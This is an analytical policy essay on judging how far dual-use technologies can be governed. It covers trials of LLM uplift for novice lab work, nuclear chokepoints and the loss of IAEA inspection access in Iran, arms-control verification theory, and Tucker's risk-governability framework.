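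Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether LLMs help beginners do laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier laboratory trials had involved ten people or fewer, or had been much shorter.

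The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Staff taught them safety and the basics of using a language model, but no biology, and gave them goals without instructions. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the companies' usual safety filters, so those filters cannot explain the result.

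Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The estimated ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without is 0.79, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter, or more than doubled it.

There were signs of a modest benefit elsewhere. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The group with models also got further through the procedures, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models would make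 success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but a very large benefit is unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial turned out to be too small. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Outside experts and experienced forecasters had also expected a large gap, predicting 12% without models and 27% with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

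### Was tacit knowledge really the obstacle?

Some of the trial's results fit the view that laboratory skill cannot be learned from a screen, but the trial does not prove it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Participants with access to the models also became less convinced over the weeks that the models were useful.

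Other results do not fit. The organisers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without models managed it. Both groups did much worse at assembling DNA, which required choosing the right materials as well as handling them. The models often recommended the wrong materials, which was a failure of explicit knowledge because the correct answer could have been written down.

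In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This removes one reason why novices failed in 2025, though it may not be enough to get a novice through the laboratory work.

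Tests on a computer gave very different results from those in the laboratory. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. An assessor who had seen only these results would have expected a large effect in the laboratory. Written tests are useful for measuring explicit knowledge, but practical skill has to be measured by having people do the work.

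The laboratory trial also did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. A real newcomer would have a harder time in those respects. On the other hand, the trial lasted only eight weeks, the participants were not expert users of language models, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

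Some biosecurity specialists think that governments rely too much on this barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak form of security. This is consistent with the low completion rates in the trial, which involved a demanding series of tasks. An assessor therefore has to specify which capability the newcomer is after, as with entry cost.

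### Skill that moves into machines

A task can come to require less tacit knowledge even if people become no more skilled. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a now-routine way of copying DNA, was once hard to get right. Dennis writes that each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later standardised the process and built it into a machine. Users now need training on the machine, but they no longer need that technician's skill.

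An assessment of PCR from its early years would therefore be badly out of date, and the same can happen to any finding about tacit knowledge. Each finding should be dated and should describe the tools and people involved, so that someone can repeat the test when either changes. Repeating the test is expensive, but the result matters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold benefit from language models.

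Automated laboratories are a reason to test again. In 2026 scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that AutoDNA reduces the skill its users need, but that people still built the laboratory, prepared its materials, restocked it and dealt with some breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and did not test whether novices could do dangerous work. For now, a novice would still need experts to build and maintain such a laboratory.

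## Checking whether the activity can be seen and its inputs withheld

A newcomer with enough money and skill may still need something that few others can supply, or may have to do work that outsiders would notice. If neither is true, a treaty or an export ban can do little. An assessor therefore looks for chokepoints, then asks whether an observer could tell what a country is doing with the technology without learning too much about its other activities.

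### What makes a chokepoint last

The best-known chokepoint is fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of every nuclear weapon. Countries get plutonium by reprocessing, or chemically separating it from used reactor fuel. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) point out that enrichment and reprocessing need large plants or give off detectable emissions, whereas the final work on a weapon can happen in a small laboratory. Governments have therefore focused on monitoring the material.

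About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, but only about a dozen enrich uranium, and four companies (Russia's Rosatom, China's CNNC, Urenco and Orano) own nearly all the commercial capacity. Even fewer countries reprocess fuel. The main exporters coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Members agree on guidelines for which goods to control and what conditions to attach to a sale, because one country's refusal achieves little if the buyer can go to another. The guidelines are voluntary, and in 2008 the members exempted India, which never signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), from their main rule on inspections.

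A chokepoint lasts if suppliers are few, buyers have no substitute and imitation is slow. Fissile material meets these conditions better than the equipment for making it. No nuclear bomb works without fissile material, but a country that cannot buy centrifuges can develop its own, as most countries in Kemp's study did.

Chokepoints also become less effective as rare capabilities become common. In the preface to the study by Harris and colleagues, the physicist Robert Rosner observes that a well-funded terrorist group can now afford a workshop with very precise machine tools. Lists of controlled goods therefore need regular revision, and some items will eventually have to be removed.

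Denying supply can speed up the erosion of a chokepoint. In 1978 the United States tightened its export law and stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors. Five years later Argentina announced that it had secretly built an enrichment plant. Its officials blamed the American cutoff, although rivalry with Brazil and a wish for independence probably mattered too. Reliable supply may protect a chokepoint better than refusal, since most countries with reactors are content to buy their fuel. Before recommending denial, an assessor should estimate how long a domestic substitute would take and what governments would do with the delay. The same applies to export controls on advanced AI chips, which give the countries they target a strong reason to make their own.

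Whether a technology's inputs can be withheld depends as much on agreement among suppliers as on the technology's physical properties. Rosner finds broad international agreement that access to nuclear weapons technology should be restricted, but no such consensus for biology or information technology. Many biologists oppose any limits on access to research findings, including findings that could help someone cause great harm.

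### The trade-off between transparency and security

Withholding inputs does not restrain countries that already have them. Other governments then need to know what those countries are doing. Spies and satellites can reveal only part of this, so governments also need inspectors, who may learn more than the inspection requires.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that an agreement has to reveal enough to convince each side that the other is complying, but not so much that either becomes easier to attack. The paper finds evidence of this problem in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War.

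Let N be the least monitoring needed to catch a serious violation, and T the most that the inspected country can tolerate. If N is no greater than T, the two sides can agree on a level of monitoring from N to T. Otherwise, no level satisfies both sides, even when both would be better off with a deal.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain how a technology's properties affect both quantities. The first property is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, N rises. They judge it by how much military and civilian versions differ physically, whether the two share a development process, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. For example, a battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones.

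The other property is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration lowers T because an inspector who comes to check one item sees many others. Inspecting a drone factory for armed models may also reveal how the company makes its best commercial power systems, whereas inspecting a nuclear power programme reveals very little about tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe measure integration by a technology's range of uses and by the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread further.

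### Twenty-four military technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a platform for weapons, since the Industrial Revolution. They checked their list against the texts of all arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. They left out components, such as semiconductors, and general aids, such as electricity and railways. They explain in their appendix that including these would have made the evidence for the theory look stronger than it was, because most would have fallen into the group with the worst prospects for arms control, when in fact states had little interest in limiting them.

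This gave them 24 technologies. Five had changed so much that the researchers split their histories in two, giving 29 episodes in total. They scored each episode as high or low on both properties and then studied the agreements and negotiating records. The counts of agreements below come from their summary of outcomes.

| Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | Prediction | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
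|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Few obstacles | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Agreements with little or no inspection | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Agreements with intrusive inspection | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | A "dead zone" with few or no agreements | 5 | 1 |

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The neutral ones include airships, railcars and torpedoes, where the victors in a war imposed limits on the losers.

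The two easiest cases were early satellites and, from 1970, long-range rockets. In a second group of cases, governments found ways to avoid revealing too much. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without any inspections, because foreign intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction by its guns, armour and engines. Aircraft and armoured vehicles are smaller and move around, so counting them sometimes required inspectors. Governments restricted where and when the inspectors could go, as in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

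The third group includes the nuclear and chemical technologies covered by the treaties with the most intrusive inspections. It also includes hypersonic vehicles and early firearms, which no agreement limited, though Vaynman and Volpe think states had other reasons not to want an agreement on them.

The dead zone consists of cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Space technology has both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have settled doubts about a spacecraft's purpose, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that they could expose sensitive information and create an unacceptable risk.

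For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they own. Other states can often observe an attack on a satellite even if they cannot verify what every spacecraft is for. But they can respond only after the damage is done.

### Missiles, reactors and microbes

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets without becoming less dangerous. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet space programme was using the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both military and civilian sites. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres, while missiles stood in underground silos. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. The United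 States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed limits on missiles in 1972 and 1979.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology remain hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and a civilian programme takes a country most of the way to a weapon. In 1967 an American official wrote that other countries could often locate a nuclear facility on their own, but usually could not know what went on inside without inspection. The NPT therefore bans members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, but lets these members enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel if they accept safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, applies these safeguards through inspections, seals, cameras and record checks.

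Vaynman and Volpe argue that countries could accept such close scrutiny because nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from other activities. West German officials, for example, feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal civilian nuclear secrets, but did not raise wider military concerns. They also thought that letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb gave the Soviets less reason to attack.

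Biotechnology changed in the opposite direction. In 1925, when it still had few uses, states agreed in the Geneva Protocol to ban the use of biological weapons, which is easier to observe than their development. Vaynman and Volpe date the change to 1953, after which molecular biology spread through medicine, farming and industry. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons themselves but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while running the huge programme that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of checks, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would put national security and companies' secrets at risk, which are the two problems that define the dead zone.

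### How much the pattern proves

How easily a weapon can be recognised seems to matter a great deal. In the table, all 18 episodes with easily recognised weapons produced some kind of agreement, compared with four of the 11 others.

The evidence for integration is weaker. Among weapons that are hard to recognise, three of the six with narrow uses produced an agreement, compared with one of the five with wide uses. If the four agreements had been distributed at random, the narrow group would have received three or more about 35% of the time.

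One coding decision also makes a large difference. Vaynman and Volpe score chemical weapons and modern biological weapons identically, as hard to distinguish, with narrow military but wide civilian uses. Yet they put chemical weapons in the group that can tolerate inspections and biological weapons in the dead zone. They justify the placement of chemical weapons by their narrow military role, but they describe biological weapons as equally specialised. The chemical treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological one has none, so the placement fits the outcomes better than it fits the scores. If chemical weapons were also placed in the dead zone, the rates of agreement would be nearly the same, at two in five for narrow uses and two in six for wide ones.

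The theory also covers what kind of agreement states reach and why, and the negotiating records are better evidence on this than the totals. In the records, officials worry about disclosure, as the theory predicts. But governments that dislike a treaty for other reasons may blame verification for convenience. By 1984 the Reagan administration had announced a large missile defence programme and begun testing its own anti-satellite weapon, so it had plenty of other reasons to reject a ban.

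The biggest omission is politics, which Vaynman and Volpe deliberately set aside to isolate the effect of technology. Other scholars attribute the missile agreements of the 1970s to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis, the rough equality of the two arsenals or better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of two negotiations in 1979 is the best reply. In June of that year, the superpowers signed a treaty on missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were getting nowhere. The same governments were negotiating both, so the general state of their relations cannot explain the difference.

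An assessor can reasonably use the four groups to identify which problem a treaty would have to solve. The groups are a poor basis for declaring a treaty impossible, because the dead zone is based on five episodes and its boundary is disputable. The scores should also be dated, because rockets, satellites, drones, firearms and biology all changed groups over time.

### Can detection keep up?

Allison and Herzog model how visibility might change by comparing technologies that help a country develop nuclear weapons in secret with technologies that help others detect it. They expect the former to grow steadily, because companies improve AI and manufacturing for commercial reasons. Detection, they say, has improved in jumps after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access in countries that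 accept it.

The model scores detection at 50 and enabling technology at 20 to start with. The further detection is ahead, the more likely others are to discover a secret programme. Allison and Herzog assume an average of one attempt every 20 years, because they suppose that each of about ten countries with full knowledge of the fuel cycle but no weapons has a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in any year. If R is the expected number of attempts that escape detection over a decade, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−R). For example, an R of 0.17 means a 16% chance.

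They then vary how fast enabling technology improves and how much governments invest in detection. In a second version, countries become up to four times as likely to attempt a programme once the balance clearly favours secrecy over detection. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years, calculated from their results.

| Initial doubling time of enabling technology | Usual upgrades to detection | Large, early upgrades | Usual upgrades, more attempts | Large, early upgrades, more attempts |
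|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well unless enabling technology improves extremely fast. If it does, they would rely more on export controls, limits on access to AI models and efforts to reduce countries' desire for nuclear weapons.

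The paper presents its model as a way to structure the question, not as a forecast, and this caution is justified. In the model, enabling technology can rise to 120, but detection never exceeds 82 even with the large upgrades, so secrecy always prevails eventually. In the slowest scenario, the paper's formula has enabling technology overtaking the improved detectors about four months after the ten-year period ends. The paper also states that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but its published formula gives a reduction of only about 6%.

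A more basic problem is that the fastest scenario takes its seven-month doubling time from general progress in AI. Better AI may well help with design and planning, but it does not shrink an enrichment plant or cut its need for uranium at the same rate. The model is still useful because it shows that improving detection two years earlier can reduce the risk more than making the improvement twice as large, but governments have usually waited for a crisis before acting.

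### What inspectors can still verify in Iran

Iran shows how quickly visibility can disappear for political reasons, whatever the state of the technology. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. But the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that inspectors had been unable to visit Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, when Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol. They still knew the stock of enriched uranium in detail. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons, and had itself verified all but 8 kg of it.

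Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement in September let inspectors back into undamaged sites, including research reactors, but Iran cancelled it in November. All inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel launched a new war on 28 February 2026. Since then the inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and September.

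The IAEA calls the result a loss of "continuity of knowledge", because each inspection confirms the last recorded stock of nuclear material and any changes since. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month. By November 2026 they had not seen Iran's stock for 17 months.

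Satellite images have filled only a little of the gap. They have shown damaged buildings and regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried. In October 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

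Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has ever visited. The IAEA had planned to go on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes the agency's report of 13 November 2026, in which the agency admits that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency also states in the report that it cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use. This reflects the agency's lack of information and is not evidence that Iran is making a bomb.

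Fissile material is still a chokepoint, but a chokepoint limits new production and does much less to control existing stocks. Grossi has estimated that Iran's uranium enriched to 60% could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Bombing the enrichment plants made it harder for Iran to produce more, but it also left the outside world less able to account for what Iran already had.

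The dispute also exposes a weakness in Vaynman and Volpe's account of nuclear inspections. They consider the risk to the inspected country modest because inspectors learn little about its other forces, but a government whose enemies want to bomb the nuclear sites themselves still has reason to worry. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. It also objected to the US State Department's $20 million reward for information on its nuclear work, suggesting that the money might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi responded by promising to protect confidential information. West Germany accepted inspections partly because they made an attack less likely, but Iran now argues that they make one more likely.

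Refusing inspectors is also risky, because other governments may assume the worst. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran replies that inspectors cannot return to the damaged sites until the war has ended for good. Even then, inspectors would have to find and measure the uranium again, and a shortfall would be hard to interpret, because the bombing may have buried or scattered some of it.

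## Combining the features into a rating

An assessor now knows roughly what a newcomer would have to spend and learn, and what outsiders could see or withhold. These findings may conflict. For example, nuclear weapons depend on a scarce material, but inspectors have lost track of Iran's stock of it. Officials need a way to combine such findings into one judgement so they can decide which technologies to regulate first.

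### Tucker's decision framework

Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, designed a procedure that officials could use to assess new technologies in those fields. *Double-Edged Innovations* (Tucker, 2010) set out an early version, and the final version appeared in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, a 2012 book he edited. Almost anything can be misused, so he limited the procedure to new technologies that could do more harm than existing ones. The assessor rates each technology as high, medium or low on nine parameters.

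| Scale | Parameter | What the assessor judges |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of misuse | Accessibility | Whether the technology is on sale, and how much capital it takes |
| Risk of misuse | Ease of misuse | How much explicit and tacit knowledge a misuser would need |
| Risk of misuse | Magnitude | Possible deaths, injuries, economic cost and social disruption |
| Risk of misuse | Imminence | Whether misuse could happen in the near, medium or long term |
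| Governability | Embodiment | Whether it consists mainly of hardware or of information |
| Governability | Maturity | How far its development has gone |
| Governability | Convergence | How many scientific disciplines it combines |
| Governability | Rate of advance | How fast it is improving |
| Governability | International diffusion | How many countries have it |

Accessibility is close to entry cost, and ease of misuse depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Tucker thinks a technology is hard to govern if it is pervasive, intangible or widely accessible, so a machine that exists in only a few countries rates well on the governability scale. Maturity is harder to interpret, because officials can identify and license the makers of an established technology but, by Collingridge's argument, will find the technology itself harder to change.

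Officials first watch for new technologies and rate their risk of misuse. If the risk is low, they keep watching. If it is medium or high, they rate governability, which determines the kinds of measure they should consider. For a technology with low governability, Tucker recommends relying mainly on "normative" measures, such as codes of conduct and training for scientists. If governability is medium, officials can add "soft law", meaning voluntary guidelines and industry standards. They should consider the full range of measures, including binding laws and treaties, only if governability is high. Finally, they compare the costs and benefits of the possible measures and choose a package that the main interest groups can accept.

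The last step can overturn the result of the earlier steps. Tucker notes that treaties take years to negotiate and may be too rigid for a fast-moving field, so voluntary guidelines may be the better choice even where a binding law is feasible. He also warns against assuming that an existing law works. For example, the American committees that oversee safety in biological research vary widely in rigour between institutions.

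### From nine ratings to two

Tucker's steps cover what to do with an overall rating but include no formula for calculating it. The choice of formula can matter more than any of the individual ratings. For example, a technology might be mature, draw on one discipline, improve slowly and exist in only two countries, but consist entirely of a computer file. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and the first four features each score 3 while the last scores 1, the average is 2.6, which rounds to high governability. If the weakest feature decides the rating instead, governability is low.

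For containment, the lower rating is more accurate, because one leak could put the file in every country. But always rating a technology by its weakest feature would be too strict. About a dozen countries enrich uranium, and inspectors can still do useful work in most of them. An assessor should therefore ask whether a bad score on one feature would cancel out the good scores on the others. It usually does when copying is cheap, but it may not when the technology has spread to a dozen governments.

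An assessor also needs to know whether outsiders can see the activity and tell what it is for, which Vaynman and Volpe consider central to arms control, and whether the owners could still change or stop the technology once they depended on it. The nine parameters cover neither, so a high governability rating is mostly a judgement that the technology can be contained.

### The result for fourteen technologies

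The 2012 book applied the framework to 14 technologies, from gene therapy to magnetic brain stimulation. According to Michael Moodie's review for the Arms Control Association, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, only chemical microprocessing devices ranked high on both risk and governability. These miniature devices control chemical reactions very precisely, which makes production safer and less wasteful. Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak concluded that choosing measures to govern the devices should be the top priority.

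Five technologies had some combination of high and medium ratings and came next in line:

- the synthesis of viral genomes
- combinatorial chemistry, which produces and tests large numbers of compounds quickly
- protein engineering
- the development of psychoactive drugs
- the synthesis of peptide bioregulators, small molecules that help to control the body's functions

It is not surprising that so few technologies ranked high on both risk and governability. Wide availability makes a technology more accessible, which raises its risk score, but it usually also means that more countries have the technology, which lowers its governability. Technologies that score high on one scale will therefore tend to score lower on the other. This makes the framework good at finding dangers that governments can do something about, but it offers much less for technologies that are both dangerous and hard to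 govern. For those, Tucker's rule leads mainly to codes of conduct, which he admits are generally less effective than formal measures. His list of measures also includes no defences, such as vaccines or software updates, although defence was the main option left once Coruna had spread.

The framework leaves out visibility, and the top-ranked technology shows why that matters. Sprinkle (2013), in a review of *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, points out that microprocessing devices take up so little space that a site using them would not look like a chemical plant to remote sensors. Governments could license the companies that make and sell the devices, but they would struggle to find a secret user. An assessment should include both facts, but the rating reflects only the ability to license companies.

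### Would other experts give the same ratings?

Moodie praises the book's case studies but doubts some of the reasoning behind the framework. He first objects that the ratings are subjective. He accepts that this is unavoidable with so many complex factors, and is reassured that a team discussed the ratings rather than one person deciding them. But he wonders whether another equally expert team would have reached the same conclusions. This matters because Tucker and Bansak wanted a new office, perhaps within the Executive Office of the President, to set priorities using the framework. Different experts could then set different priorities and direct the money elsewhere.

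A small trial has since tested this. *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Advances in Science and Technology* (Bowman, Husbands and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop held in Geneva in August 2019, during meetings on the Biological Weapons Convention. Almost 30 specialists from 17 countries split into groups of about 12 to 15. Each group used both the assessment part of Tucker's framework and a similar framework from the US National Academies to examine two invented cases. In one, researchers working on a vaccine for an animal disease accidentally created a strain that could spread between people. In the other, researchers engineered a gut microbe to treat a serious hospital infection.

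Whichever framework they used, the groups were more worried about the virus and saw less reason for near-term concern about the microbe. This agreement is only weak evidence that the ratings are reliable. With only two cases, two groups that ranked them at random would agree half the time, and most people would probably find the virus more alarming even without a framework. The reported agreement is also about the level of risk, so it does not show that experts would agree about governability.

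The workshop was more informative about why experts disagree. Some participants had interpreted the same term differently, and others had pictured different settings, such as a large, well-equipped laboratory or a poorer one. These differences emerged quickly in discussion, and the groups could then clarify or resolve them. An assessor should therefore record the assumptions behind each rating, because a rating of "medium" alone doesn't show whether the experts had the same kind of laboratory in mind.

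Some disagreements come from the parameters themselves. Sprinkle finds embodiment hard to define and notes that one of the book's contributors, Alexander Kelle, objected to it because DNA is a physical substance that also encodes information. Sprinkle also observes that many of the technologies complement one another, so several chapters have similar conclusions. If so, the 14 cases provide fewer than 14 independent tests of the method.

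### Presumed intent and the choice of measures

Tucker's framework assumes that someone will want to misuse the technology. He thought there was too little evidence about motives, especially those of terrorists and other non-state groups, to rate them. Moodie agrees that intent is hard to judge, even for intelligence agencies, but argues that a risk assessment should still include it. He cites the book's own history of the V-series nerve agents, in which people had to choose to turn a civilian compound into a weapon.

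This objection is fair if officials treat the result as a probability. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons never did, and a rating that presumed intent would have overstated the danger from all of them. The presumption does less harm if the rating is meant only to show what a determined misuser could do. A better approach would be to publish that rating with a separate, more tentative judgement about who might want to try.

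The focus on malice also leaves out accidents, as Sprinkle complains. Tucker's 2010 volume itself describes a costly one, the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain, which investigators traced to a faulty drainage pipe at a government laboratory. A scale for the risk of misuse would have missed it because nobody had misused anything.

Moodie's remaining complaint is that the book repeatedly recommends "tailored" packages of measures but gives officials almost no help in putting one together. The 2010 version partly answers him with a menu that sorts measures by whether they are hard law, soft law or normative, and by whether they apply to a state, an institution, an individual, a product or a piece of knowledge. Tucker also shows how measures can apply at different stages. With synthetic DNA, governments could register the machines that make it, license the companies that sell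 it, or have those companies screen their orders. Some companies had already written their own screening rules, which prompted the US government to propose voluntary guidelines.

An official still can't tell from the menu which items to choose or how well they work together. The menu also doesn't solve a problem that Moodie considers urgent, which is that people who want to misuse a technology will probably go where the rules are weakest. A package designed for the United States may therefore have little effect on them.

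### Nuclear, biological and information technology on one line

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences study compared three broad fields instead of scoring individual technologies. A 2006 report from the US National Academy of Sciences had already placed nuclear, biological and cyber weapons on a spectrum by how far governments could hope to stop their spread. Harris uses a similar spectrum for governability, with nuclear technology at the most governable end, information technology at the other, and biology in between. This table summarizes the features she gives as reasons, as they stood in 2016.

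| Feature | Nuclear | Biological | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origins | Military | Civilian | Civilian |
| Making a weapon | Material difficult and costly to produce | New pathogens increasingly easy and cheap to produce, but hard to turn into weapons | Often very easy and cheap, but advanced weapons are challenging |
| What governments can control | A few materials and types of plant | More than 125 pathogens and toxins, and nine categories of equipment | No special materials or facilities |
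| Who has it | 15 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants | Many kinds of laboratory in many countries | Anyone with a computer |
| Civilian uses | Energy and research | Extensive, including medicine and farming | Unlimited |
| Possible harm | Mass death and destruction | Mass death of people, animals or plants | Economic damage, with deaths only indirectly |

Tucker adds physical reasons for the gap between nuclear and biological technology. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium do not exist in nature, and they give off radiation that instruments can detect from a distance. Inspectors can also weigh them and compare the result with the records. Dangerous microbes occur naturally, multiply and cannot be detected from a distance, so inspectors cannot keep an exact account of them.

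The order is convincing, but some of the features support it less neatly than the table suggests. Harris notes that early computers did military work, including code-breaking and calculations for the atomic bomb, so it is doubtful that their origins were "civilian". Tucker's framework counts the harm a technology can do towards risk, but Harris counts it towards governability, because governments have been readier to restrict technologies that could kill huge numbers of people. That is probably true, but it concerns how much governments want control, not how easy the technology is to control. If a disaster changed their minds, a technology could move along the line without any change in its physical properties.

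The number of rules is also a poor measure of governability. Harris lists 27 kinds of governance measure, from treaties to codes of ethics, and gives an example wherever one exists. Biology has 25 of them, nuclear technology has 22 (one only partial) and information technology has five, yet Harris considers nuclear technology more governable than biology. One of the two measures that biology lacks is international oversight to check that countries are not making weapons, which may matter more than several of the others combined. Some of biology's entries also rest on a single example with limited reach, such as a Danish law or the policy of one society's journals.

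### Why cyber weapons escape control

Herbert Lin, who wrote the chapter on information technology in the study by Harris and colleagues, gives four reasons why so few controls on cyber weapons exist:

- The underlying technology is everywhere, and making a cyber weapon is too easy.
- Governments find cyber weapons too useful to give up, especially for spying.
- Many attacks are little more than a nuisance, and even the worst do not threaten a society's existence as nuclear or biological weapons can, so no strong taboo has formed.
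- People can acquire the necessary expertise in so many ways that no set of rules could stop them all.

Lin knows about the last of these from experience, as he was one of the high-school students who worked out how to penetrate computer systems several decades ago. He also explains why attaching conditions to research funding, which works in biology, is of little use for cyber weapons. Governments pay for much biological research, but cyber weapons seldom come from scientific research. Their makers look for weaknesses in existing products and write programs to exploit them.

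Only two of Lin's reasons, the ease of making a cyber weapon and the many routes to expertise, are features of the technology. The other two depend on what governments want, so they could change. Harris concludes from all three fields that governments rarely accept limits on themselves unless many lives are at stake or they get something valuable in return. A cyberattack that killed thousands of people might therefore produce a treaty against certain kinds of attack. The weapons would still be as easy to build, so the treaty would have to restrict their use.

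### What has changed since 2016

The physical features in the nuclear column have changed least, but the controls built on them have weakened. In 2016 Harris cited the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme as a sign of progress and suggested that its unusually strong inspection terms could be a model for other countries. Iran has since kept inspectors away from its enriched uranium, although the material is as scarce and as easy to measure as before.

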